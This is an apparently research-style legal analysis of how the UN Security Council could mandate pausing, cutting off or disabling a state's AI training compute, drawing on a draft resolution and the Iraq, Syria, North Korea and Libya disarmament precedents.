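Graham (2024), in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, observes that the Charter's provisions are often brief and vague and that states and the Council have not applied them uniformly. In practice, it is safer to treat permanent damage without the host state's cooperation as force and to have the Council authorize it as such. If the Council authorized force unnecessarily, it would lose little legally. If it authorized only non-forcible measures, a state that destroyed the cluster's hardware would have a weak claim to be acting within the Council's mandate.

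Under Rule 76 of Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, the Council, once it has found a threat to the peace, can authorize cyber operations as non-forcible measures and, if those are inadequate, as forcible ones. The manual gives the example of a state that is developing a nuclear weapon, has ignored the Council's demands and has withstood sanctions. The Council could authorize other states to disrupt the programme by cyber operations. The example would be close to the hypothetical case if the programme were a training run, although it takes for granted that the programme threatens the peace. The manual is expert opinion, as Schmitt stresses, and does not bind governments.

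De Souza Dias notes that even military measures in this field may need partnerships with technology companies, because private firms control much of the infrastructure. The vendor may be the only party that can make a chip accept new firmware, the low-level software that controls it. If so, a mandate addressed only to air forces and cyber commands would leave out the actor best able to disable the chips without explosives.

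The methods of disablement fit on the ladder roughly as follows:

| Method | Power needed | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the training run | Article 40 or 41 | The host state |
| Refusing chip licences or closing cloud accounts | Article 41 | States where the companies operate |
| Cutting external network links or imported power | Article 41 | Neighbours and states that control the links |
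| Halting chips remotely without damaging them | Probably Article 41 | The vendor, on its government's orders |
| Removing or destroying chips with the host state's cooperation | Article 41 | The host state and inspectors |
| Permanently damaging chips by malware or a kill switch without its cooperation | Treat as Article 42 | States that the Council authorizes |
| Raiding or bombing the data centre | Article 42 | States that the Council authorizes |

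### How an order reaches a company

The Council's orders bind governments, but companies hold most of the chips and cloud accounts. Article 48 lets the Council require action from only some members, so it might name the few states whose companies design advanced chips, make them or supply the machines to make them. This could be faster than ordering every member to act, since those governments control most of the supply.

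Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would need separate treatment because it is not a UN member and China, a permanent member of the Council, would not accept a resolution that named Taiwan as a state. The Council usually addresses its sanctions to "all States," which leaves open whether Taiwan is one. Taiwan has chosen to follow UN sanctions in the past, and it banned trade with North Korea in 2017.

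Each government then has to make the order binding on its companies. In the United States, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Article 41 measures by regulating economic relations and communications. In Hong Kong, the government makes regulations with criminal penalties. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council lists the duties in resolution 1929, including the duty to seize and dispose of prohibited items. National law can also conflict with Security Council measures. In 1971, the US Congress passed a law that let American firms import chrome from Rhodesia despite a UN embargo.

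De Souza Dias suggests that the Council could address technology companies directly, for instance by requiring cryptocurrency exchanges to check transactions against its sanctions lists. The Council has made demands of armed groups and individuals before, so on one view it can bind private parties without going through a state. But a cloud company that ignored such a demand would face no fine or prosecution until a government provided for one in its domestic law.

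### What happened with SWIFT

The removal of Iranian and North Korean banks from SWIFT shows how much of the work of carrying out sanctions falls to national authorities. SWIFT is a cooperative based in Belgium that carries the messages banks use to order international payments. Banks that lose access to it find foreign business very difficult, much as an AI developer without its own chips would struggle to operate if it lost its cloud account.

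The Council never ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iran. It required states to freeze the assets of a few Iranian banks, such as Bank Sepah, but its demands on the wider banking system were weaker. Crail, writing for the Arms Control Association, distinguishes the mandatory restrictions in resolution 1929 from steps it only calls for, such as "appropriate measures" to keep banks out of transactions that might help Iran's nuclear and missile work. The European Union went further in March 2012 and banned financial messaging for the Iranian banks on its own list. SWIFT, which must obey EU law, disconnected about thirty banks within days. American lawmakers had also been threatening SWIFT with sanctions.

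SWIFT restored most of the Iranian banks' connections in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted its sanctions. In November 2018 it suspended some of them again, after the United States withdrew from the deal. Neither the UN nor the EU required this, and the EU opposed the American policy. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but it was also exposed to American sanctions.

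The UN had required more in the case of North Korea. The Council had listed three North Korean banks that were still using SWIFT in early 2017, so states already had to freeze the banks' assets. SWIFT suspended the three that March, after the Belgian authorities said they would no longer authorize services to them. Within days it also dropped the four remaining North Korean banks, which were not on the UN list, because they no longer met its membership criteria.

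A Council order about AI compute would probably go through the same stages. A vendor that controls licences for most of the chips in a cluster could cut off a state as effectively as SWIFT, but only if its home government tells it to act. A willing government may be able to order this without the Council, as the EU did in 2012. A Council mandate adds more when other suppliers would otherwise take the vendor's place, because it would require their governments to refuse as well. It also gives the vendor a reason to cut off a customer without appearing to act from commercial or national favouritism. But the order could take effect too late. The Council listed one of the North Korean banks four years before it was disconnected, and a training run would finish in much less time than that.

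### When other treaties get in the way

Governments and companies will worry about breaking other commitments by complying with a Council order. Article 103 of the Charter addresses part of this concern by putting Charter obligations above those in other treaties. The other treaty remains in force, but a member need not perform it where it conflicts with Charter obligations.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has an exception for action that members take under their Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a state that banned chip exports on the Council's orders should not lose a trade dispute over it. Investment treaties pose more of a problem, because a foreign company that owned part of the data centre might claim that the state that ordered the shutdown had destroyed its investment. That state could invoke Article 103 of the Charter, and its position would be strongest if the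 Council had ordered the measure.

The difference between an order and a permission matters because Article 103 refers to obligations. Many lawyers extend it to authorizations, since otherwise a treaty could still bind a state that volunteered to carry out a Council mandate the treaty forbade. In resolutions 1874 and 1929, the Council avoided most of this problem by deciding "to authorize all States to, and that all States shall" seize prohibited goods, which gave states both the permission and the duty.

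Article 103 does not mention private contracts. A developer that had prepaid for a year of computing could sue the cloud company for closing its account, and the company would have to rely on a change in the law or a clause in the contract as its defense. The Council can reduce that risk by requiring states to reject such claims, as it did in 1991 for contracts disrupted by its embargo on Iraq.

### A draft resolution for the hypothetical case

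A resolution "acting under Chapter VII of the Charter" might contain the following operative paragraphs (the numbered paragraphs that state what the Council decides).

1. *Determines that the continued training run at the facility identified in the annex, and the host state's refusal to permit its inspection, constitute a threat to international peace and security.* This makes the finding that Article 39 requires. It relies on the refusal as well as the size of the run, because size alone is a weak ground.

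2. *Demands that the host state suspend the run within 72 hours and neither copy nor transfer the resulting model, and decides that it shall comply.* This is the counterpart of resolution 1696, with a deadline short enough to matter. The second half of the sentence prevents the host state from continuing from a saved copy elsewhere. "Decides" makes the duty explicit under Article 25.

3. *Decides that the host state shall give inspectors appointed by the Secretary-General immediate access to the facility, its records and its staff.* The IAEA was already inspecting Iran when the Council ordered a suspension, but there is no equivalent for AI compute. Without this paragraph nobody could verify the pause.

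4. *Decides that all States shall prevent the supply to the host state of the chips, parts, software licences and remote computing services listed in the annex.* Listing services covers the developer who moves the work to rented machines abroad. Each government would have to apply the ban to its own companies.

5. *Decides that States with jurisdiction over the suppliers named in the annex shall require them to suspend the operation of the listed chips by any available technical means that does not damage them or endanger essential services.* This turns existing licence locks and kill switches into a duty, using Article 48 to select the states that control them. The limit on damage keeps it under Article 41. It requires nobody to build a new back door, so it has no effect on chips without such controls.

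6. *Decides to authorize all States to, and that all States shall, seize and dispose of prohibited items found in their territory, including by rendering them inoperable.* The wording comes from resolutions 1874 and 1929 and does not permit entry into the host state.

7. *Decides that, if the Secretary-General reports that the run has not stopped, the host state shall within ten days surrender the listed chips for removal or destruction under international supervision.* The host state could avoid losing its hardware by obeying the earlier paragraphs. If it cooperates at this stage, the chips can be destroyed without force.

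8. *Decides that all States shall ensure that no claim lies in connection with any contract whose performance these measures prevent.* This protects the cloud company and the chip vendor from the customers they have to cut off.

9. *Authorizes the States named in the annex, if the host state has not complied with paragraph 7, to use all necessary means to disable the listed chips, and requests them to report to the Council every seven days.* This is the Article 42 paragraph. It would cover destructive malware, a raid or a strike, and it names the actors and the target so that the permission does not spread to the rest of the host state's industry. Members would be most likely to strike this paragraph out. If they did, they could add a line like the one in the preamble to resolution 1929, where they stressed that nothing in the resolution compelled states to use or threaten force.

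10. *Decides that these measures shall end after twelve months unless the Council extends them, or earlier if the Secretary-General reports full compliance.* The end date gives the host state a reason to comply and prevents the sanctions from continuing indefinitely because the Council cannot agree to lift them.

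## How did the Council have Iraq's weapons programmes destroyed?

Paragraph 7 of the draft resolution, under which the host state would surrender its chips for destruction, has a precedent in Iraq. On 3 April 1991, five weeks after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its means of building a nuclear bomb. Inspectors worked there for more than seven years and destroyed most of what they found, but they could never establish that they had found everything.

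### What Iraq had to accept

The terms are in section C of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which the Council adopted under Chapter VII. Paragraph 8 obliged Iraq to "unconditionally accept the destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The order also covered stocks of agent, components, and the facilities for research, development, support and manufacture. Because the wording allowed a choice of method, inspectors could blow up a missile, fly uranium out of the country, or leave a building standing once it could no longer be used for its former purpose.

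The Council assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA, which already had the expertise, and Iraq had to place all nuclear material usable in a bomb under the IAEA's exclusive control. The agency set up a separate Action Team for the job because its ordinary inspectors had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years without discovering the weapons programme. No inspectorate existed for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons or its missiles. The treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, and governments were still negotiating a treaty against chemical weapons. The Council therefore created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq had to hand its chemical and biological items over to UNSCOM but destroy its missiles itself while UNSCOM watched. UNSCOM could also designate undeclared sites for the IAEA to inspect.

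The Council set a short timetable. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where. The Secretary-General and the IAEA had 45 days to submit plans for disposing of it, and the work was to be finished within 45 days of the Council approving those plans. Plans for long-term monitoring were due within 120 days. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, many Council members and inspectors expected the job to take perhaps a year.

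Twelve members voted for the resolution, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq spent most of its letter of 6 April complaining that the resolution was unjust, but accepted it near the end. Five days later the Council's president recorded that the acceptance was irrevocable and unconditional, that Iraq's National Assembly had agreed to it, and that the formal ceasefire was therefore in effect. As a UN member, Iraq had to comply whether or not it accepted. Its acceptance made it harder to argue later that the terms were unlawful, although Iraq had little choice after its defeat, with foreign troops on its soil.

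The Council also made Iraq's export income depend on disarmament. It had banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council approved a compensation scheme for the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had done everything required by paragraphs 8 to 13. The test for lifting the ban on selling goods to Iraq was vaguer. The Council would review that ban every sixty days in the light of the government's "policies and practices". Iraq thus had a clear reason to disarm, but while Saddam Hussein was in power, the Council's members never agreed that it had finished.

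### The inspectors' powers

Resolution 687 required Iraq to accept urgent inspections but did not specify what inspectors could do. UN officials settled this with the Iraqi government in an exchange of letters in May 1991, which gave inspectors powers that no international inspectorate had held before. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), the letters allowed inspectors to go to any location without notice, copy records, interview people, take aerial photographs, and send samples abroad for analysis.

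Iraq began resisting almost at once. In late June inspectors tried to intercept vehicles carrying undeclared calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep the inspectors away. Inspectors later seized the machines and had them destroyed, according to the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work.

The Council responded on 15 August by unanimously adopting *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which condemned Iraq's violations and demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of the banned programmes. Iraq had to give immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle, let UNSCOM fly its own aircraft, and stop moving, hiding or destroying anything relevant. It also had to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The Council determined that Iraq no longer owned the nuclear items due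 for destruction.

Five weeks later an IAEA team found a large collection of documents on Iraq's attempt to build a bomb. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back, the inspectors refused to surrender the rest, and the team spent four days in the site's car park. Iraq let them leave with the documents only after the Council's president warned of enforcement action. Over the next seven years, Iraq repeatedly refused something, the Council objected, and Iraq gave way when members seemed ready to act together. UNMOVIC's first lesson from the whole episode is that an inspectorate needs the united support of the permanent members, because the inspected state will exploit any split.

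### Destroying some equipment and watching the rest

Destroying the weapons would not have stopped Iraq from making new ones, so on 11 October 1991 the Council adopted resolution 715, approving the monitoring plans, which had no end date. The plans also extended the missile ban from ballistic missiles to other delivery systems (UNMOVIC, 2005). In the record of the UN Security Council debate, one speaker, apparently Iraq's, called the scheme "a new type of occupation" by remote control and warned that other countries could be next. Iraq declared the plans unlawful and did not accept them until 26 November 1993.

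Monitoring was necessary because much of the equipment had civilian uses. A fermenter can grow anthrax or yeast, and a machine tool that shapes missile parts can also make parts for an oil pump. Inspectors decided what to destroy mainly by looking at each item's history. They treated equipment that Iraq had bought or used for a banned programme as part of that programme and generally had it destroyed, even if Iraq could have put it to civilian use. Iraq could keep equipment with no such history under supervision.

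Iraq contested this rule early in 1992, when it asked to convert equipment from its missile programme to civilian production. UNSCOM refused. On 28 February the Council's president reaffirmed that UNSCOM alone determined which items had to be destroyed. Without that ruling, Iraq could have negotiated over each machine separately by proposing a harmless use for it.

To supervise what Iraq kept, inspectors first made a baseline survey of each factory or laboratory and its equipment. They tagged important items so that later teams could tell whether any had gone missing, and put cameras and other sensors where banned work might resume. From 1994, resident teams based at a monitoring centre in Baghdad visited the sites and compared them with Iraq's declarations. Iraq sometimes resisted monitoring even of equipment it was allowed to keep. In the summer of 1993 it refused to let UNSCOM put cameras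 at two stands for testing missile engines, and agreed only after the Council's president warned of serious consequences.

Tags and cameras could not track goods that Iraq bought later. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted a large shipment of missile components on its way to Iraq, and inspectors recovered similar parts from the bed of the Tigris, where Iraqis involved in the purchase had allegedly dumped them. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996), the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1051 on 27 March 1996 to monitor such trade. Exporting states had to notify a joint UNSCOM–IAEA unit in New York of sales of listed dual-use goods, and Iraq had to report the same goods, so the unit could look for mismatches. An inspection team followed the paperwork to border crossings, customs offices, trading companies and the factories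 that received the goods. The resolution let Iraq import dual-use goods openly, but made any undeclared purchase grounds for suspicion.

The hardest choices were in the biological programme. Iraq had told inspectors that Al-Hakam, an isolated plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, made protein for animal feed, and it later used the plant to make a bacterial pesticide. UNSCOM doubted Iraq's account and kept the site under observation. After Iraq admitted that Al-Hakam had been its main factory for biological warfare agents, pesticide production was no longer a reason to spare it, and the entire plant was demolished under UNSCOM's supervision in May and June 1996. Iraq had also made biological agent at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant in Al-Dora, a Baghdad suburb. UNSCOM had the equipment used for the agent destroyed and the high-containment ventilation disabled, but left the building standing.

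### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied that the country had a biological weapons programme. The government had decided to hide a substantial part of its arsenal. That summer, as inspections began to seem more intrusive than it had expected, it secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared.

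In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had destroyed weapons without international supervision, in breach of resolution 687. By its own account it had destroyed about ninety missiles and, according to UNMOVIC, more than 24,000 chemical munitions that it had never declared. The destruction also ruined the evidence of what Iraq had held. Iraq told the Council in 1997 that it had kept no written or visual records because it had not expected to have to prove anything to anybody. Inspectors had to dig up fragments in the desert and work out how many weapons they came from. Meanwhile Iraq had hidden some of the equipment it claimed to have destroyed.

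By the end of 1994, UNSCOM had strong suspicions about germ weapons. On 1 July 1995, faced with UNSCOM's evidence, Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme but denied having put any agent into weapons. Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government evidently feared what he would reveal. It announced that he had been hiding information from the inspectors, and it took UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to a chicken farm where Kamel had supposedly stored the documents. Iraq now admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. It then disclosed more about VX, an exceptionally lethal nerve agent, and about its attempt to build a nuclear bomb.

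The papers damaged UNSCOM's confidence in its own work. *Disarmament* (1999), UNSCOM's last major report, concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the commission for four years, and that it had to revise favourable findings based on taking Iraqi declarations at face value. After seeing the papers, inspectors concentrated on investigating concealment, with more document searches and interviews. They also began to visit the security services they believed were hiding the material. In March 1997 a special team inspected seventeen sites, most of them belonging to the Special Republican Guard or to intelligence agencies.

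Kamel also told inspectors, in an interview in Jordan, that he had ordered all the chemical weapons destroyed after the war and that nothing remained of the other banned weapons either. This turned out to matter more than his other information, but UNSCOM could not easily rely on it because he had directed much of the deception and no records supported his account. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and the regime had him killed within days.

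### What the inspectors destroyed

In March 1998 UNSCOM (1998) published its own totals for what had been destroyed under its supervision:

| Programme | Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 48 operational long-range missiles, 30 chemical warheads and 14 conventional warheads |
| Launchers | 6 mobile launchers, 28 operational fixed pads and 32 pads under construction |
| Chemical munitions | 38,537, filled and empty |
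| Chemical warfare agent | 690 tonnes |
| Precursors (the chemicals used to make agent) | More than 3,000 tonnes |
| Chemical production equipment | 426 pieces, and 91 related analytical instruments |
| Biological weapons | The whole Al-Hakam plant, and other production equipment and materials |

The chemical stocks took up most of the effort. Many of the shells were damaged or leaking, so destroying them in Iraq was safer than moving them abroad. UNSCOM had a plant set up at Al-Muthanna, formerly Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, to burn mustard agent and break down nerve agents chemically. The article *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed* describes a two-year operation by about 100 experts from 23 countries, which eliminated the declared stockpile by June 1994.

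The IAEA Action Team finished its main work at about the same time. It oversaw the demolition of Al-Atheer, where Iraq meant to design and assemble a bomb, and removed the last highly enriched uranium from Iraq in February 1994. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, counts sixteen buildings related to nuclear weapons that the inspectors destroyed and a uranium mine that they sealed. Its combined list for both bodies puts the number of missiles slightly higher, at 57.

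These totals measure how much inspectors disposed of, but the Council had ordered Iraq to give up all its prohibited weapons. To check whether Iraq had complied, UNSCOM tried to draw up material balances for Iraq's weapons, comparing what Iraq had made or imported with what it had used, lost or destroyed. The method worked best for imported missiles, because the supplier's figures gave a reliable starting total. UNSCOM accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud-type missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. For chemical weapons, the starting totals came from Iraq, and UNSCOM warned that it had not verified many of them. It did not attempt a balance for biological weapons.

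A document that an inspector found in July 1998 shows how much could depend on that starting total. According to the document, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so 6,000 more might have been left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it.

Smaller gaps worried UNSCOM as well. Iraq said that soon after the war it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have decayed since. But the agent in a dozen mustard shells that inspectors recovered in 1997 and 1998 was still 94 to 97 per cent pure. Inspectors also could not confirm that about 500 aerial bombs had been destroyed, because too little of them was left. Iraq had filled some bombs of that type with biological agent.

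### How the inspections broke down

The searches for concealed material took inspectors to places the regime cared about most. In March 1996 Iraq delayed teams at five sites for up to seventeen hours. That June UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive, as a concession to its security concerns, but the disputes continued. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside one such site filmed people inside moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river. Iraq then barred inspectors entirely from a further category, "presidential sites".

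On 29 October 1997 Iraq demanded that all Americans working for UNSCOM leave, and two weeks later it expelled them. UNSCOM then withdrew most of its other staff. Russia negotiated their return within days, but the argument over access to presidential sites continued until Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad in February 1998. He and the Iraqi government agreed on special procedures for eight sites. Inspectors had entered all eight by early April, and in May the Council welcomed the improved access.

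The dispute then shifted from access to buildings to the burden of proof. In August 1998 Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had to disclose and UNSCOM had to verify, and that reversing these duties would risk serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information. On 31 October Iraq ended all cooperation.

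By then Iraq was also accusing UNSCOM of working for American intelligence. UNSCOM had come to depend on a few governments for money, staff and technical support. The Council had made Iraq liable for the costs, but until 1996 Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions. It had spent close to $120 million by October 1996, when its chairman warned that it might have to start closing down in January. Its funding became more secure when it began to receive 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue. In 1998 more than 40 of the roughly 60 people in its New York office were still on loan from governments. The United States also supplied the U-2 surveillance plane, and national laboratories analysed the samples, sometimes with no second laboratory to check the result.

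American newspapers reported early in 1999 that Iraq's accusation of espionage had substance. UNSCOM had used listening equipment to learn how Iraqi security units moved material ahead of its inspections, and American agencies had helped to run the operation. According to the *Washington Post*, those agencies had also hidden equipment in the relay system for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. The listening operation served UNSCOM's mandate, at least in part, because Iraq was hiding material. By intercepting military communications, the agencies used the Council's authority as cover for one member's espionage, to which the Council had never agreed. UNMOVIC does not endorse the espionage charge but acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM was "under the influence of the US". It lists complete independence, both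 in fact and in appearance, as a prerequisite for any future inspectorate.

The revelations came too late to affect the inspections. On 16 December 1998 Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, withdrew the inspectors hours before the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned.

### The successor body

In December 1999, with resolution 1284, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Several of its rules addressed the intelligence scandal. Nearly all its staff were UN employees, who owed their duty to the organization. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but were not to receive information in return. It bought most of its own equipment. It also split each sample so that Iraq could keep a portion, and at least two laboratories had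 to analyse the rest independently.

Iraq did not admit the new UNMOVIC inspectors until November 2002. At its peak, the team in the country numbered more than 200. UNMOVIC drew up a working list of about 100 unresolved disarmament issues, later grouped into 29 clusters. It also oversaw the destruction of about 65 Al-Samoud missiles, which had exceeded the range limit in tests. The inspectors left in March 2003, days before the American-led invasion. UNMOVIC officially closed on 29 February 2008, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile Chronology* (2008).

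### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States, Britain and Australia sent their own search team of more than a thousand people, the Iraq Survey Group. It could go anywhere, read captured files, and question detained officials. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, published its main findings in autumn 2004.

The group found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and had decayed since. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and the group saw no credible sign that production had resumed. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had given up its plans for a new biological programme after losing Al-Hakam. The group recovered a small number of old chemical munitions, and American and Iraqi troops found some 5,000 more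 over the following years, mostly corroded leftovers from the 1980s. Iraq had, however, been developing missiles that would exceed the 150-kilometre limit.

On this evidence, the mandate largely achieved its purpose, and considerably earlier than the governments enforcing it believed. The inspectors' contribution is harder to judge, because Iraq itself destroyed most of the hidden weapons. But it began that secret destruction only after inspections had started, and UNMOVIC reports that Kamel and other senior Iraqis described the inspections as a deterrent to resuming banned work. UNMOVIC also reports that Iraq returned to banned missile activities between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to recover his weapons capability once sanctions ended. It found no written plan and relied heavily on interviews, but if its conclusion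 is right, the disarmament would have lasted only as long as Iraq was being monitored.

These findings show that much of what Iraq claimed about its weapons in 1998 was true. UNSCOM still had good reason to refuse to certify Iraq, which had made false declarations for four years and had no records of the secret destruction. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa, which admitted its past weapons programme and invited inspectors to verify that it was over. Those inspections went smoothly, and the inspectors accepted South Africa's declaration. Iraq had to prove that nothing was left after it had destroyed the evidence, and inspectors could respond to each new disclosure by asking what else it was hiding. UNMOVIC calls proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

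Fear inside the regime made the truth harder to establish. In 2003 inspectors were still trying to account for, among other things, anthrax that Iraq claimed to have destroyed. According to the Survey Group, scientists from the biological programme had poured out some of it in 1991 near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. They did not tell the inspectors because they were afraid of what he would do if he found out where they had dumped it.

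## How far does the Iraq precedent carry over to AI compute?

Resolution 687 is a legal precedent for ordering a host state to surrender its chips, since it left Iraq no lawful way to refuse. But Iraq's compliance also depended on its defeat in war, an oil embargo, agreement among the permanent members, and inspectors who had years to finish. Few of these would help against a host state that is a month from completing a model.

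### What the Council can now order

The obvious objection to citing Security Council resolution 687 as a precedent is that it set the terms for ending a war. Under paragraph 33, the formal ceasefire took effect only when Iraq accepted those terms. The preamble cites Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, its past use of chemical weapons and its unprovoked missile attacks. On this view, the Council was dictating peace terms to an aggressor, so the resolution is weak evidence of what the Council may demand of a state that has attacked nobody.

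Resolution 1718 largely answers that objection. The Council adopted it unanimously on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, when nobody was fighting North Korea. The text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2006). Acting under Chapter VII, the Council decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes "in a complete, verifiable and irreversible manner" and give the IAEA more access to people, documents and facilities than its existing safeguards agreement required.

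A stronger objection is that these orders concerned weapons that treaties already banned or restricted, while AI chips are ordinary merchandise. The best reply is that the Council also restricted ballistic missiles, which no general treaty forbids states to own. It made Iraq give up those with a range above 150 kilometres, and in 2006 it told North Korea to suspend its whole missile programme. Both orders restricted one state's otherwise lawful equipment, and the Iraq order set a numerical limit, as a compute cap does. But Iraq had just fired such missiles at its neighbours. The missile clauses show that the Council can choose this remedy once it has found a threat to the peace, but they do little to establish that a training run is such a threat.

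### Syria, North Korea and Libya

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to an American estimate quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament plan in Geneva, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118 on 27 September.

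Unlike resolution 687, resolution 2118 does not state that the Council was acting under Chapter VII. *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (United Nations, 2013) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, stressed this at the vote and said the text allowed no coercive measures, while the American secretary of state, John Kerry, called the resolution legally binding. The text supports both views. Syria had to comply because the Council wrote "decides" and recalled Article 25, but the Chapter VII measures the Council promised in case of disobedience would have needed another vote. A host state that refused to cooperate with a resolution of this type could still argue that its data centres are a domestic matter, an argument Syria had given up by agreeing to cooperate.

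The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, set the detailed timetable. It wrote that its decision "does not create any precedent for the future". That statement applies to the OPCW's decision and not to the Security Council's resolution, but the host state's lawyers would certainly quote it.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all later destroyed, but the declaration was false. Syria had listed 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there are another 100, according to AP (2026). In May 2026, seventeen months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. They verified the destruction of 42 bombs that August. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that these bombs were unfilled, and that 19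 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open. Russia's delegate told the Council in September that OPCW staff had politicized the file and dragged it out for more than ten years, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), but the weapons found in May make that hard to accept.

North Korea "totally rejected" resolution 1718 and carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. Inspectors returned in 2007, after North Korea agreed in talks with five other governments to disable its Yongbyon reactor complex in exchange for fuel and other benefits. Technicians chose steps that would take about a year to reverse. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and was extracting plutonium again within months.

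Libya disarmed without a Security Council order. On 19 December 2003 it renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, and it accepted a 300-kilometre limit on its missiles, according to Kile's *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological*. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* reports that American and British teams dismantled the nuclear equipment in 2004 under IAEA oversight. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that observers have cited several possible reasons for the decision. Bush administration officials credited their own robust policy, while others pointed to years of sanctions and patient negotiation. The British government called the decision voluntary and peaceful in a statement archived by the Acronym Institute.

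Libya also had less to lose than Iraq. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records that Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but never received their rotating parts, and that it told the agency it had produced no enriched uranium. As in Iraq, the surviving records were incomplete. But Libya had opened its sites and made its people available, and the IAEA accepted its account as "not inconsistent" with the agency's findings, a phrase it uses when it cannot confirm a claim but has no credible evidence against it. UNSCOM never trusted Iraq that much, because Iraq had lied for four years.

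| Case | Legal form | Consent | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Chapter VII order (resolution 687) | Accepted after defeat | Ceasefire, trade embargo, threat of renewed force | Weapons gone, but inspectors could not prove it |
| Syria, 2013 | Binding decision, Chapter VII not invoked (resolution 2118) | Joined the Chemical Weapons Convention | Threat of American air strikes, Russian pressure | Declared stock destroyed, part of the programme hidden |
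| North Korea, 2006 | Chapter VII order under Article 41 (resolution 1718) | Refused | Sanctions on arms, technology, luxury goods and assets | Five more nuclear tests |
| Libya, 2003 | Political commitment and existing treaties, no Council order | Volunteered | Sanctions relief, and perhaps fear of attack | Nuclear equipment removed, some chemical weapons hidden |

The legal form explains little of the difference in results. North Korea ignored one of the clearest orders, while Libya gave up its nuclear programme without receiving one. In Iraq, Syria and Libya, outsiders got a fuller account of the weapons programmes only after the government fell. In 2011, for example, Libya's new authorities declared mustard agent and artillery shells that Muammar Gaddafi had kept back. A mandate to disable AI compute would presumably leave the host state's government in office, so outsiders might not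 get a similarly full account of its compute.

### The conditions in the hypothetical case

Unlike Iraq in 1991, the host state has not lost a war. The Syrian case suggests that a credible threat of air strikes can substitute for defeat, at least for a first round of disarmament. But the United States made that threat without Council authorization, and states seeking a mandate are trying to avoid acting that way. In the draft resolution, the threat would have to come from paragraph 9, the paragraph members are most likely to delete.

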